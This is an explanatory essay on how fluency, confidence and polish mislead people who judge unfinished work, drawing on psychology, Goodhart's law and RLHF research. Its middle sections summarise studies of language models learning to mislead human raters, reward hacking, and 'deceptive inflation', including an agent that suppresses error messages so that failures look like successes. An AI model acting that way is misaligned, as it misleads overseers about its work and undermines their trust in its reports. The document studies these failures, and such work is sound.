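# Fluency, confidence and polish as misleading cues when judging partial work

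## Judging unfinished work and the surface cues people use

People often have to judge a piece of work before anyone can know how good it is. An editor takes on a novel after reading three chapters, or a manager looks at a prototype and decides whether to pay for the rest. Because they can't yet see the quality that matters, they rely on how easily the work reads, how sure its author sounds, and how finished it looks. These cues are sometimes misleading. Psychologists have studied them for decades, and they now matter to developers of AI systems too, because developers train language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own) partly on people's quick judgments of the models' answers.

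One example is a web browser from January 2026. Cursor, a company that sells AI tools for programmers, set hundreds of AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks on their own) to write it from scratch. Lin, the engineer behind the project, reported in a company blog post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code, and showed the result on video. Cursor's chief executive wrote on X that the browser "kind of works", and his post got over 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*.

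Two days after the blog post, a critic tried to build the program from its public code. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported 34 errors from the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) and could not find one clean build among the last hundred saved versions. Three days later, the programmer Simon Willison followed build instructions that had since appeared, and a working window opened. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note that shares its title with Lin's post, Willison (2026) found that Google's home page displayed mostly correctly, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus icon. Both findings were accurate when they were made, but embedding-shapes had also inferred from the errors that the code was "very far away" from a functional browser, and Willison's result counts against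 that. A failed build shows that the code does not run today, but it is much weaker evidence of how much work remains.

**Partial work** is work judged before it is complete or before anyone knows its result: a draft, a prototype, a pitch, one step of a longer task. Its **eventual value** is how good it proves to be once people have finished it, used it or fully checked it. A demonstration shows only the work as it stands, which can differ greatly from its eventual value. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) describes a later demonstration in which the browser loaded pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly, with JavaScript switched off because the agents had not finished the engine that runs it. Someone who only watched the pages appear could easily have missed that the browser lacked a major part.

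We don't yet know what the browser will be worth, but we do know what became of the first iPhone, which was also half-working when Steve Jobs presented it on 9 January 2007. According to Macmillan's *The Moon Mission*, an excerpt from Fred Vogelstein's book *Dogfight* that relies heavily on the memories of one Apple engineer, the phone could then play part of a song but crashed on a whole one. It could handle sending an email and then browsing the web, but not the reverse order. By trial and error, the engineers had found a fixed sequence of tasks, which they called the golden path, on which the phone seemed to work. Jobs kept several units on stage so that he could switch when one ran out of memory. The phone went on sale that June, and the World Economic Forum's *The iPhone is 10 years old* (2017) puts sales since then at more than 1 billion. Spectators who inferred from the smooth demo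 that the phone was nearly finished were wrong. It did have a future, but a single success can't show whether those who inferred that from the demo had read the evidence well or were lucky.

People can also make the opposite mistake and underrate nearly finished work because it looks plain. In Joel on Software's *The Iceberg Secret, Revealed* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky recalls showing a client's executives a web project with almost all of its code complete. The graphic designer had yet to choose fonts and colours, so it was in plain black-and-white type. The executives complained about the look for the entire meeting, though fixing it took only about a day. Spolsky estimates that the user interface is about a tenth of the work on a program, and that the visible pixels are less than a hundredth once bug fixing is included. These figures are a practitioner's guesses and the meeting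 is one anecdote, but the phone and the web project show that work can look either more or less complete than it is.

### Cues, and three that matter here

A **cue** is an observable feature from which a judge infers a quality they cannot observe directly. For example, people use the signal bars on a phone to judge radio reception, which they cannot see. **Cue validity** is how strongly a cue is associated with the quality in a given setting. Signal bars normally have high validity. At Steve Jobs's first iPhone demonstration they had none, although they looked the same as on any other phone, because the engineers had programmed the display to show five bars whatever the real signal, so that the audience would not notice if the radio crashed and restarted. Cue validity therefore has to be established separately for each setting, and a judge who learned to trust a cue in one setting may keep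 trusting it in another where it is worthless.

**Processing fluency** is the felt ease of perceiving, reading or understanding something, and **disfluency** is felt difficulty. *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, a paper on aesthetic judgment, describes two kinds of fluency that researchers distinguish. Perceptual fluency is ease in recognizing something, such as crisp print as opposed to a faint photocopy, while conceptual fluency is ease in working out what it means. The feeling is hard to use as evidence because it has many possible causes. A page can be hard to read because its argument is muddled, the print is poor or the reader slept badly, and the reader may not be able to tell which. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* gives the example of students who leave an exam expecting a good mark if it felt easy and a bad one if it felt hard.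 They are right often enough to keep relying on the feeling, but some are surprised by their mark.

Expressed confidence is how sure a source sounds. It may not match how sure the source is, and may match the facts even less. The **confidence heuristic** is the assumption that a more confident source is more likely to be right. Its reliability depends on **calibration**, the match between how confident a source is and how often it is right. A forecaster who says "90% sure" about a hundred matters is well calibrated at that level if about ninety turn out as she said, and listeners then have good reason to take her confidence seriously. Many sources are less well calibrated. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that people rating language models' answers approve flawed ones when the answers are assertively worded or long,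 or when they flatter the rater's own views.

**Polish** is how finished a work's presentation is, in language, layout, sound or delivery, and it can change while the content stays the same. For the iPhone launch, Apple's engineers spent weeks fitting extra circuit boards to the demonstration phones so that the big screen could mirror the display without showing Jobs's finger. The work added nothing to what the phone could do, and nobody knew whether the extra electronics would make its other faults worse.

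Fluency, confidence and polish often occur together, but they are distinct. Polish is a property of the work, confidence is how firmly its author states a claim, and fluency is how easily the person judging the work can process it. The same article, with the same typesetting, may be easy reading for a cardiologist and hard for everyone else. A hesitant speaker can have polished slides, and a handsomely printed proof can be very hard to follow. A mechanic's note scrawled on the back of a receipt, "it's the fuel pump, no question", is confident and easy to understand but unpolished. An experimenter who wants to know which cue influenced a judge has to vary one and hold the others constant, which takes care because better layout usually makes text easier to read too.

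### Unfinished work and unchecked work

People judging partial work tend to rely on surface cues partly because there is no result to inspect. The audience at the iPhone presentation in January 2007 could not look up how the phone had sold. Checking what does exist also takes time. embedding-shapes had to go back through a hundred versions of a very large program, whereas watching a video takes almost no effort. Sometimes the owner of the work forbids checking, as Apple did when it let nobody from the public touch an iPhone after the presentation, for fear that even the best prototypes would not hold up to a close look. The surface is visible from the first second and easy to examine, so it is understandable that a judge in a hurry relies on it.

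Some of these reasons apply equally to work that is complete but unchecked. A marker with three minutes to read a student's finished proof may not be able to tell whether it is valid, but could find out with an afternoon to spare. If the proof is unfinished, an afternoon's study would improve the marker's forecast but could not establish whether the student will find the missing step, because that has not happened yet. On 14 January the Cursor browser was both unchecked and unfinished. Anyone could check whether its public code compiled, and embedding-shapes did, but compiling the code could not establish whether the project would grow into something people use.

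Wen and colleagues gave their judges finished answers, which limits how far the results apply to drafts. In a reading task, the judges had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, while the people who had determined the correct answers worked without a time limit. For programs, the judges had ten minutes. An answer that the experimenter treats as correct in this way is a **gold label**. Experimenters like finished material because they can score every judgment at once, without waiting years to see how a start-up fares. The results show what people do when they can see the surface of a work but not its quality, and people who judge drafts are in that position too. But the results do not show how well the surface of a draft predicts the finished book, which would require evidence from drafts.

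### Why AI developers care about quick judgments

Human judgments matter more when people use them to shape the thing being judged. In **reinforcement learning**, a system tries things out, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored highly. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, the scores derive from people's judgments, and the process has three steps.

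1. People rate a collection of the model's outputs. They may mark each one, or see two answers to the same question and say which is better.
2. The developers train a second model, the **reward model**, to predict those ratings. It can then score any number of new outputs without a person in the room.
3. The developers train the language model itself, which in this role they call the **policy**, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

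Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: what the developers want, such as a correct answer; the rating that a person with limited time gives; and the reward model's imitation of that rating. Only the imitation is used in the third step. If raters tend to mistake an assured tone for correctness, the reward model will learn to give assured answers high scores, because that predicts the ratings, and the policy will then earn reward by sounding assured. **Reward hacking** means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The model need not intend this, since training strengthens whatever scored well.

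For long tasks, developers can reward single steps instead of whole answers, so that people judge partial work in the strict sense. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, in which an overseer rewards each step according to how useful it seems likely to be, regardless of the actual outcome. The aim is to leave an AI agent no incentive for long schemes that its overseer does not understand. But all the foresight in training then has to come from the overseer's judgment. If the overseer approves a bad step because the explanation attached to it reads well, the reward stands even if the step later leads to failure. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve reward hacking within a single step, and that letting the agent explain its step before the overseer scores it can make such hacking more likely. Good steps may also look bad. In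 the second game of AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move baffled top players and seemed a blunder. They understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer who scored the move when it was played would probably have marked it down.

### Four measures of judging accuracy

To describe how well people judge, suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 40 right and 60 wrong, and a judge accepts or rejects each one.

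| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Output is wrong | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

**Correctness** is the share of outputs that are right, here 40%. It describes the model and has nothing to do with the judge. The **approval rate** is the share of all outputs that the judge accepts as correct, 50%. The **error rate** is the share of all verdicts that are mistaken: the judge accepted 24 wrong outputs and rejected 14 right ones, which makes 38%. The **false positive rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, 24 out of 60, or 40%. (It is easy to confuse this with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 24 out of 50, or 48%.)

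Neither an error rate nor a false positive rate means much alone. An error rate of 38% is only slightly better than the 40% a judge would get by rejecting everything unread, and that judge would have a false positive rate of zero.

Suppose further training leaves correctness at 40% but makes the wrong outputs more convincing, so that the judge accepts 36 of the 60 and treats the right ones as before. Approval rises from 50% to 62%. The false positive rate rises from 40% to 60%, and the error rate from 38% to 50%, which is worse than the 40% the judge would get by rejecting everything. A developer who tracked only approval would report progress. Wen and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2024, though others dispute the interpretation of their experiment. They computed the false positive rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in which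 questions it failed would not be mistaken for a change in how convincing its wrong answers were.

Approval is the only one of the four measures that anyone can compute without gold labels, which partly explains why it is so often the one available. Partial work can't be labeled until there is an outcome and someone has decided what a good outcome would be. For example, Lin told Willison that his team never meant the browser to be production software and wanted to observe how a large group of agents behaves. Compared with Chrome, the project was far from finished in January 2026, but it had already produced what Lin wanted from an experiment on agents.

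## When a surface cue carries information, and what selecting for it does

Judging by cues often works well. The standard account of how people do it is the **lens model**, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, illustrate it with a tourist in Manhattan estimating the heights of skyscrapers. The tourist can't measure a building but can count its floors and compare it with its neighbours. In Brunswik's terms, the height is the distal criterion, and the visible features are proximal cues that act as the lens through which the judge sees it.

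A cue's ecological validity is how accurately it represents the criterion, the quality being judged. Cue validity can also be measured as the probability that the quality is present when the cue is. A cue's utilization is the weight the judge gives it, which can differ greatly from its validity. For a tourist estimating a building's height, the number of floors is a good guide even if the tourist doesn't count them, and the tourist may be influenced by a gleaming façade that has nothing to do with height. Brunswik called a judge's success achievement, defined as the correlation between the judge's estimates and the truth. It is high when the judge gives the most weight to the most valid cues.

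Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, set out the equation that researchers use to break achievement down. Leaving out a usually small term for patterns that a weighted sum of cues misses, it is

achievement = knowledge × predictability × consistency.

Knowledge is how well the judge's weights match the right ones, predictability is how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the criterion, and consistency is how steadily the judge applies the same weights. Suppose the cues in three chapters of a novel can predict its eventual reception with a correlation of 0.6. If an editor has knowledge of 0.9 and consistency of 0.8, their judgments will correlate with the reception at about 0.43, the product of the three values. Even a flawless editor would reach only 0.6. Low predictability often limits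 how accurately people can judge partial work, and reading the same cues more carefully cannot raise it.

Achievement varies widely between tasks. In the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, achievement was 0.75 for managers and sales staff predicting advertising sales for *Time* magazine and 0.12 for professional analysts predicting the returns on securities. It was roughly zero for pathologists whose ratings of the severity of Hodgkin's disease, made from biopsy slides, were compared with how long the patients lived. Like someone judging partial work, these judges did not know the outcome, but the studies did not isolate fluency, confidence or polish.

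People can learn which cues to trust if someone tells them after each judgment whether they were right. Scholten and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which learners did well even in noisy tasks, though they applied their rules inconsistently. Before they have learned, people tend to rely on how noticeable a cue is rather than how valid it is, which is a reason to worry about polish because it is very noticeable. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies with feedback, reasoning that managers and doctors seldom find out how accurate their judgments were.

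### The argument that easy statements are usually true

People tend to believe a statement more readily when they have met it before, partly because repetition makes it easier to process. Psychologists have often treated this as a bias. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend it. They count fluency as a reliable cue if a fluent statement is true more than half the time, and they work out when that holds using Bayes' theorem:

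P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

If repetition makes a false statement just as fluent as a true one, then P(fluent | true) and P(fluent | false) are equal among statements a person has already met. The two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, so the probability that a fluent statement from this set is true is simply P(true), the share of true statements in the set. If that share is above half, these fluent statements are more likely true than false.

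The argument therefore depends on people encountering more truths than falsehoods, and Reber and Unkelbach give some reasons to think they do. Speakers mostly say what they believe. One study of cancer information found inaccuracy rates below 2% both on Wikipedia and in a professionally reviewed database. There is also only one correct height for the Great Pyramid and any number of wrong ones, so people should hear the correct one more often than any particular wrong one.

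All this is plausible, but it assumes that true and false statements feel equally easy. If 90% of the statements someone has met are true, a fluent one among them has a 90% chance of being true, the same as one drawn at random, so fluency adds nothing to the estimate. The calculation justifies trust in an honest environment, but it does not show that ease can separate the true statements from the false ones there. Reber and Unkelbach note that their assumption may be wrong, because false statements may fit less well with what people know and so feel harder, which would help their case. They also acknowledge that little research has examined how fluency and truth go together outside the laboratory.

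In their illustration, if 90% of fluent statements are true and people accept 60% of them, roughly the rate in one experiment, then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the judgments are correct. That is better than chance, but someone who accepted every fluent statement would be right 90% of the time.

A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's article supplied a contrasting example, which they print in a footnote. Suppose that only one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and that a third of the true statements but only a thousandth of the false ones are fluent. A fluent statement then has about a 25% chance of being true. Fluency fails the more-than-half standard, yet it is very informative, because it raises the probability of truth from 0.1% to 25%. Reber and Unkelbach reply that people only have to judge the statements they actually encounter, which is fair for their purpose. But someone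 choosing between drafts needs a cue that distinguishes good drafts from bad ones, whether or not more than half of the fluent ones are good.

Their argument also concerns complete statements that nobody has checked. When an editor reads a draft for the first time, its fluency can't come from having read it before, so it must come from something else, such as clear prose or a familiar structure. The argument has exceptions even for statements. Reber and Unkelbach name advertising and political campaigns, in which people repeat falsehoods on purpose, and describe experiments in which participants learned to take fluency as a sign of falsehood.

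### What a polished draft tells the judge

Suppose an editor has 100 drafts, and 40 are sound, meaning they would hold up under a full check. Polished drafts make up 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 32 | 18 | 50 | 64% |
| Unpolished | 8 | 42 | 50 | 16% |

Before looking at a draft, the editor should give it a 40% chance of being sound. Polish raises this to 64%, and lack of polish lowers it to 16%. Accepting every polished draft and rejecting the rest leads to 26 mistakes per 100 drafts, compared with 40 for rejecting everything, so relying on polish is sensible here.

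Now suppose that polish becomes cheap and 80% of the unsound drafts have it too.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 32 | 48 | 80 | 40% |
| Unpolished | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40% |

Polish now carries no information, although only the unsound drafts look different from before. If the editor keeps to the old rule, the approval rate rises from 50% to 80%, the false positive rate from 30% to 80%, and the number of mistakes from 26 to 56.

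In between, the cue is weak but still useful. If 60% of the unsound drafts are polished, a polished draft has a 47% chance of being sound, and an unpolished one has a 25% chance. Most polished drafts are unsound, but an editor with room for only a few should still start with them.

One possible reason sound drafts are polished more often is that careful authors check both the argument and the spelling. Another is **costly signalling**, the idea in economics that a display is good evidence of a quality when people who lack the quality would not find it worthwhile. Suppose acceptance is worth ten hours of work to any author. Polishing takes four hours for someone who understands the material and fifteen for someone who doesn't, because muddled thinking is hard to write up clearly. Only the first author will polish, so the editor can treat polish as evidence of understanding. If a writing tool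 cuts the job to one hour for both, both will polish, and the editor can no longer use polish to tell them apart.

Polish carries information because it takes some authors four hours and others fifteen, and acceptance is worth an amount of work between the two. If it took everyone four hours, everyone would polish, and if it took everyone fifteen, nobody would. Real authors vary in their skill and in how much they want to be accepted, so a realistic cue is more like 80% against 30% than 100% against zero. Selecting for polish was also hard on the people who wrote the eight sound but unpolished drafts, some of whom might have been writing in a second language. Making polish easy for everyone could help these writers but also remove the information that made the rule work for everyone else. Field data would be needed to show how far this has happened.

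### Choosing the best-looking of many

Judges often pick the best-looking of many candidates or reward people for looking good, and then **Goodhart's law** applies. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

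*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure so far that its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the two are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to score long answers highly, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate manipulation of the measure, as when writers polish drafts they know are unsound.

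It is tempting to conclude that choosing by a flawed measure makes things worse. In the simplest case it doesn't. Let each candidate have quality q and style s, which are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge cannot separate them and sees only the score

S = q + b·s,

where b is the weight that style gets. The judge takes the highest score out of 100. The expected quality of the winner follows in a few steps.

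1. The variance of the scores is 1 + b², so their standard deviation is √(1 + b²).
2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore 2.51 × √(1 + b²).
3. Quality contributes 1 of the 1 + b² units of variance, so a candidate with score S has an expected quality of S/(1 + b²).
4. Substituting the winner's score gives an expected quality of 2.51/√(1 + b²).

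The same steps work for other numbers of candidates, with a different constant in place of 2.51.

| Candidates | b = 0 (style ignored) | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.03 |

A candidate picked at random would have an expected quality of 0, so even the judge with b = 3 does better than chance, and improves with more candidates. But picking the best of 100 with b = 3 gives slightly lower expected quality than picking the best of three while ignoring style. The score also overstates the winner's quality. With b = 3, the best of 100 has an expected score of 7.93, of which only a tenth is quality.

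A judge who knows b can correct that expectation by dividing the score by 1 + b². This is the remedy *Embedded Agency* refers to when it calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat. The correction prevents disappointment but doesn't change the ranking. To choose better, the judge needs separate information about style or quality, for instance from reading all the drafts in the same plain format.

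The correlation between S and q, which is achievement in Brunswik's model, equals 1/√(1 + b²), so the winner's expected quality is achievement times 2.51. If scores and outcomes followed normal distributions, judges with the security analysts' achievement of 0.12 could expect the top scorer of 100 to be only about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality. With the *Time* forecasters' 0.75, the figure would be about 1.9.

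### When more selection stops helping

Selection can improve quality only if quality varies among the drafts. If all 100 drafts are equally good, the judge can only choose between their styles. Similarly, a language model in training that cannot find the right answer to a question can still learn to state a wrong one more confidently.

Quality can actually fall if it trades off against style. Let the correlation between q and s be r instead of zero. The expected quality of the best of 100 is then

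2.51 × (1 + b·r)/√(1 + b² + 2b·r).

With b = 3, this reaches zero at r = −1/3, where choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. At r = −0.5 it is −0.47, so the winner is on average worse than a random candidate. At r = +0.5 it is 1.74, more than twice the 0.79 that the same judge gets when style and quality are unrelated. Heavy reliance on style is therefore harmful, wasteful or fairly harmless depending on r, which the judge usually does not know.

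If b is below 1, the winner's expected quality cannot fall below average at any correlation, because 1 + b·r stays positive. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove a related result for a judge who accepts every candidate above a bar rather than picking the best of a fixed number. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the error varies less than the goal, the expected value of the goal keeps rising as the bar goes up. Meanwhile, the correlation between score and goal among the accepted candidates shrinks towards zero, so the score becomes less useful for ranking them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart.

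A trade-off between quality and style may be absent from the original pool of drafts but appear once authors respond to the judge. Suppose an author has ten hours, and each hour adds one unit to either quality or style. Under a judge with b = 3, an hour on style adds three points to the score and an hour on quality adds one, so an author who cares only about the score will spend all ten hours on style. Under a judge with b = 0.5, the same author will spend them all on quality. When quality and style are independent, choosing among finished drafts can at worst miss better ones, but announcing the scoring rule in advance can lead authors to produce worse drafts.

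Another exception, which needs no trade-off, arises when the error has heavy tails. The normal distribution has light tails, meaning extreme values are very rare. With heavy tails, a few candidates are so misleadingly impressive that they win on style alone, however large the pool. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of quality and has sufficiently heavier tails, then as the bar rises, the expected quality of whatever passes eventually falls back to the average of the whole pool. If the independent error has suitably light tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further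 is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case, which is mildly reassuring about those models but not conclusive for RLHF in general. The reassuring half of the theory also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate this condition. They cite experiments in which training a model too far from its starting point on an imperfect reward eventually lowered its true performance.

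### Feedback from someone who sees only part of what happened

The reward can differ from true quality when the rater can't see parts of a task. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF does when an AI system sees the whole situation but the person rating its finished run sees only some of it, such as a log file.

In their model, the rater looks at the log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the run by its average value under that belief. The rater usually prefers whichever of two runs has the higher average value, and does so more reliably when the gap is wider. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns each run's apparent value instead of its actual value, and the policy it scores highest is the one whose runs look best to the rater.

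A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its actual value, or zero if it does not. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its actual value exceeds its apparent value, or zero if it does not. Lang and colleagues average each error over a policy's runs and compare the trained policy's averages with those of the truly best policy.

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the trained policy has a higher overestimation error than the truly best policy and also a higher apparent value.
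- **Overjustification** means that it has a lower underestimation error than the truly best policy but also a lower actual value.

They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are different, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. (The proof excludes ties, in which a truly best policy also looks best.) The reason is short. On average,

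apparent value = actual value + overestimation − underestimation.

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower actual value. Its value must therefore be either overestimated more or underestimated less than that of the truly best policy.

To illustrate deceptive inflation, Lang and colleagues imagine an agent that installs a software package and can suppress error messages. A successful installation appears in the log whether or not errors are suppressed, but the rater can't tell from an empty log whether the agent skipped the job or hid a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success is worth 6, a visible failure −3, a hidden failure −4 because it is harder to repair, and a skipped job 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Installing openly is then worth 1.5 on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 1. But a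 rater who thinks an empty log has only a 10% chance of concealing a failure values it at −0.4, so suppressing errors appears to be worth 2.8. Training will favour suppression unless the rater puts that chance above 75%. In simulations with their own numbers, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where they had predicted from their theory.

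Their example of overjustification is a package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can turn on a long log, which proves the work was done but which the rater would rather not read. If the rater is too suspicious of silence, training favours the long log. Trusting silence more doesn't solve the problem, because skipping the installation is also silent and can't produce a visible error. In the simulations, the agent moved from the long log to skipping the installation as the rater's trust rose.

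As with reward hacking, neither definition requires an intention to deceive. In Filan's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with one of the paper's authors, Emmons explains that they deliberately left out the agent's internal reasoning so that behaviour learned by trial and error counts. He compares overjustification to a child carrying a broom through the living room so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, will see him cleaning. Filan likens this to costly signalling, but Emmons points out that the burden here falls on the parents, rather than on the sender as in economics. Filan also suggests that developers worried about what their systems are doing might welcome some overjustification, since they learn something from it. It is still a loss by the theorem's standard, but that standard doesn't include the value of information that would help in building the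 next system.

Lang and colleagues think their simplified model of people is too favorable, so problems in practice could be at least as bad. They also tested a remedy: giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater can see and believes. In four small simulated cases, this led to the truly best policy three times, once by luck. The remedy requires knowing the rater's beliefs, which is hard even with one rater and a short log. Even perfect knowledge of those beliefs would not always help. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so ratings based on the log cannot show how differently the rater would value the two behaviors.

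## Laboratory experiments on ease of processing

Relying on polish is reasonable when careful authors polish their drafts more often than careless ones. To test whether ease sways people even when it carries no information, psychologists keep the content of a message fixed and change only how easily people can take it in, for example by showing the same sentence in a darker colour. Any difference between the judgments is then an error. Such experiments can show whether people rely on fluency, and roughly how much, but not how often it misleads them outside the laboratory, where ease and quality may go together.

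### How a feeling becomes a judgment

The usual explanation is that reading, listening or remembering feels easy or hard, and people attribute that feeling to something, usually whatever they are thinking about at the time. They then interpret the feeling using a **lay theory**, an everyday belief about what makes thinking easy or hard, such as "familiar things are easier to read" or "clever people explain things clearly". Most of these beliefs are correct, but people make errors because they notice the feeling more readily than its cause.

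The lay theory people apply often depends on the question they are trying to answer, as Whittlesea and colleagues showed in 1990. When a clear display made a new item easy to see, people tended to think they had seen it before. They also tended to judge the display as clearer or longer-lasting when the item was easy to see because it had appeared before. Similarly, a draft that reads easily might make one reader believe its claims and another admire its author.

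How easily examples come to mind can influence a judgment more than how many there are. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either a few or many times when they had behaved assertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Those who recalled many had more evidence of being assertive but rated themselves lower, apparently because finding so many examples was hard.

Difficulty should stop influencing people's judgments once they notice that its cause is irrelevant, and sometimes it does. Novemsky and colleagues (2007) found that a hard-to-read font stopped affecting people's choices once they realised the font was causing the difficulty. People can also overcorrect for the difficulty. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, gave some readers a text from a printer that was obviously low on toner, and they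 rated its author as more intelligent than readers of a clean copy did.

People are also more sensitive to changes in ease than to a steady level of it. Reviews such as *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) therefore argue that fluency should matter most when it varies from one item to the next. An editor who reads a clear draft straight after a muddled one should notice its clarity more than an editor who reads only the clear draft.

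### Legible print and repeated statements

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones more often.

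The effect was small, with a d of 0.13, meaning that the average ratings differed by 0.13 standard deviations. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, a random item from the favoured set gets a higher rating than a random item from the other set about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

Even this small effect is now in doubt. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments, one of them preregistered. People read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones, so the contrast made reading easier, but it didn't make people more likely to believe the statements. An unexpected switch from hard to easy text made no difference either. After pooling their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers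 had thought.

Repetition has a larger and much better documented effect. In a typical experiment, people first read a set of trivia statements, perhaps rating how interesting each one is. Later they judge the truth of a list that mixes those statements with new ones. Researchers can compare a repeated statement's truth rating with its own earlier truth rating or with the ratings of new statements. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 51 studies, found an effect size (d) of 0.39 for the first comparison and 0.53 for the second.

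*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The data suggested that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. At that size, a repeated statement would get a higher truth rating than a new one about 60% of the time. Results varied a great deal between studies, and the study features that Ye and colleagues recorded accounted for only about 37% of that variation.

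In their comparisons, repetition affected people who had at most five seconds to judge a statement about as much as people who took as long as they liked. That makes sense, since someone who doesn't know a piece of trivia has nothing to check it against, however long they think. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. What people did when they first saw a statement mattered more. The later effect of repetition was only 0.10 if they had to judge the statement's truth then, compared with 0.42 if they did something irrelevant.

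The pooled data also show no sign that participants trusted fluency less when more of the statements were false. Reber and Unkelbach argue that trusting fluency is reasonable because people mostly encounter true statements, which implies that people should trust it less where falsehoods are common. Participants may have had little chance to discover how many of the statements were false, so perhaps they applied a habit that serves them well in everyday life.

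Researchers have not settled whether ease of processing is what makes repeated statements seem true. The rival **referential theory** holds that repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, and that people judge a statement true when those links form a coherent whole. The two explanations may both be right, since well-connected ideas also come to mind more easily. In two preregistered experiments with 468 participants, Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach found that actually repeating statements had a larger effect than merely telling people that they had been repeated. Encountering a statement again therefore matters, but the reason may not be ease.

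Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their judgments of truth. Repetition may also make the source of a statement seem more credible. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) covers four preregistered experiments on this effect.

### How far knowledge and training help

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition increased belief in a statement even when participants had the knowledge to judge it correctly. They proposed that people first rely on how easily they process a statement and consult their knowledge only if that does not lead to a judgment, rather than consulting their knowledge first and relying on ease when they have none.

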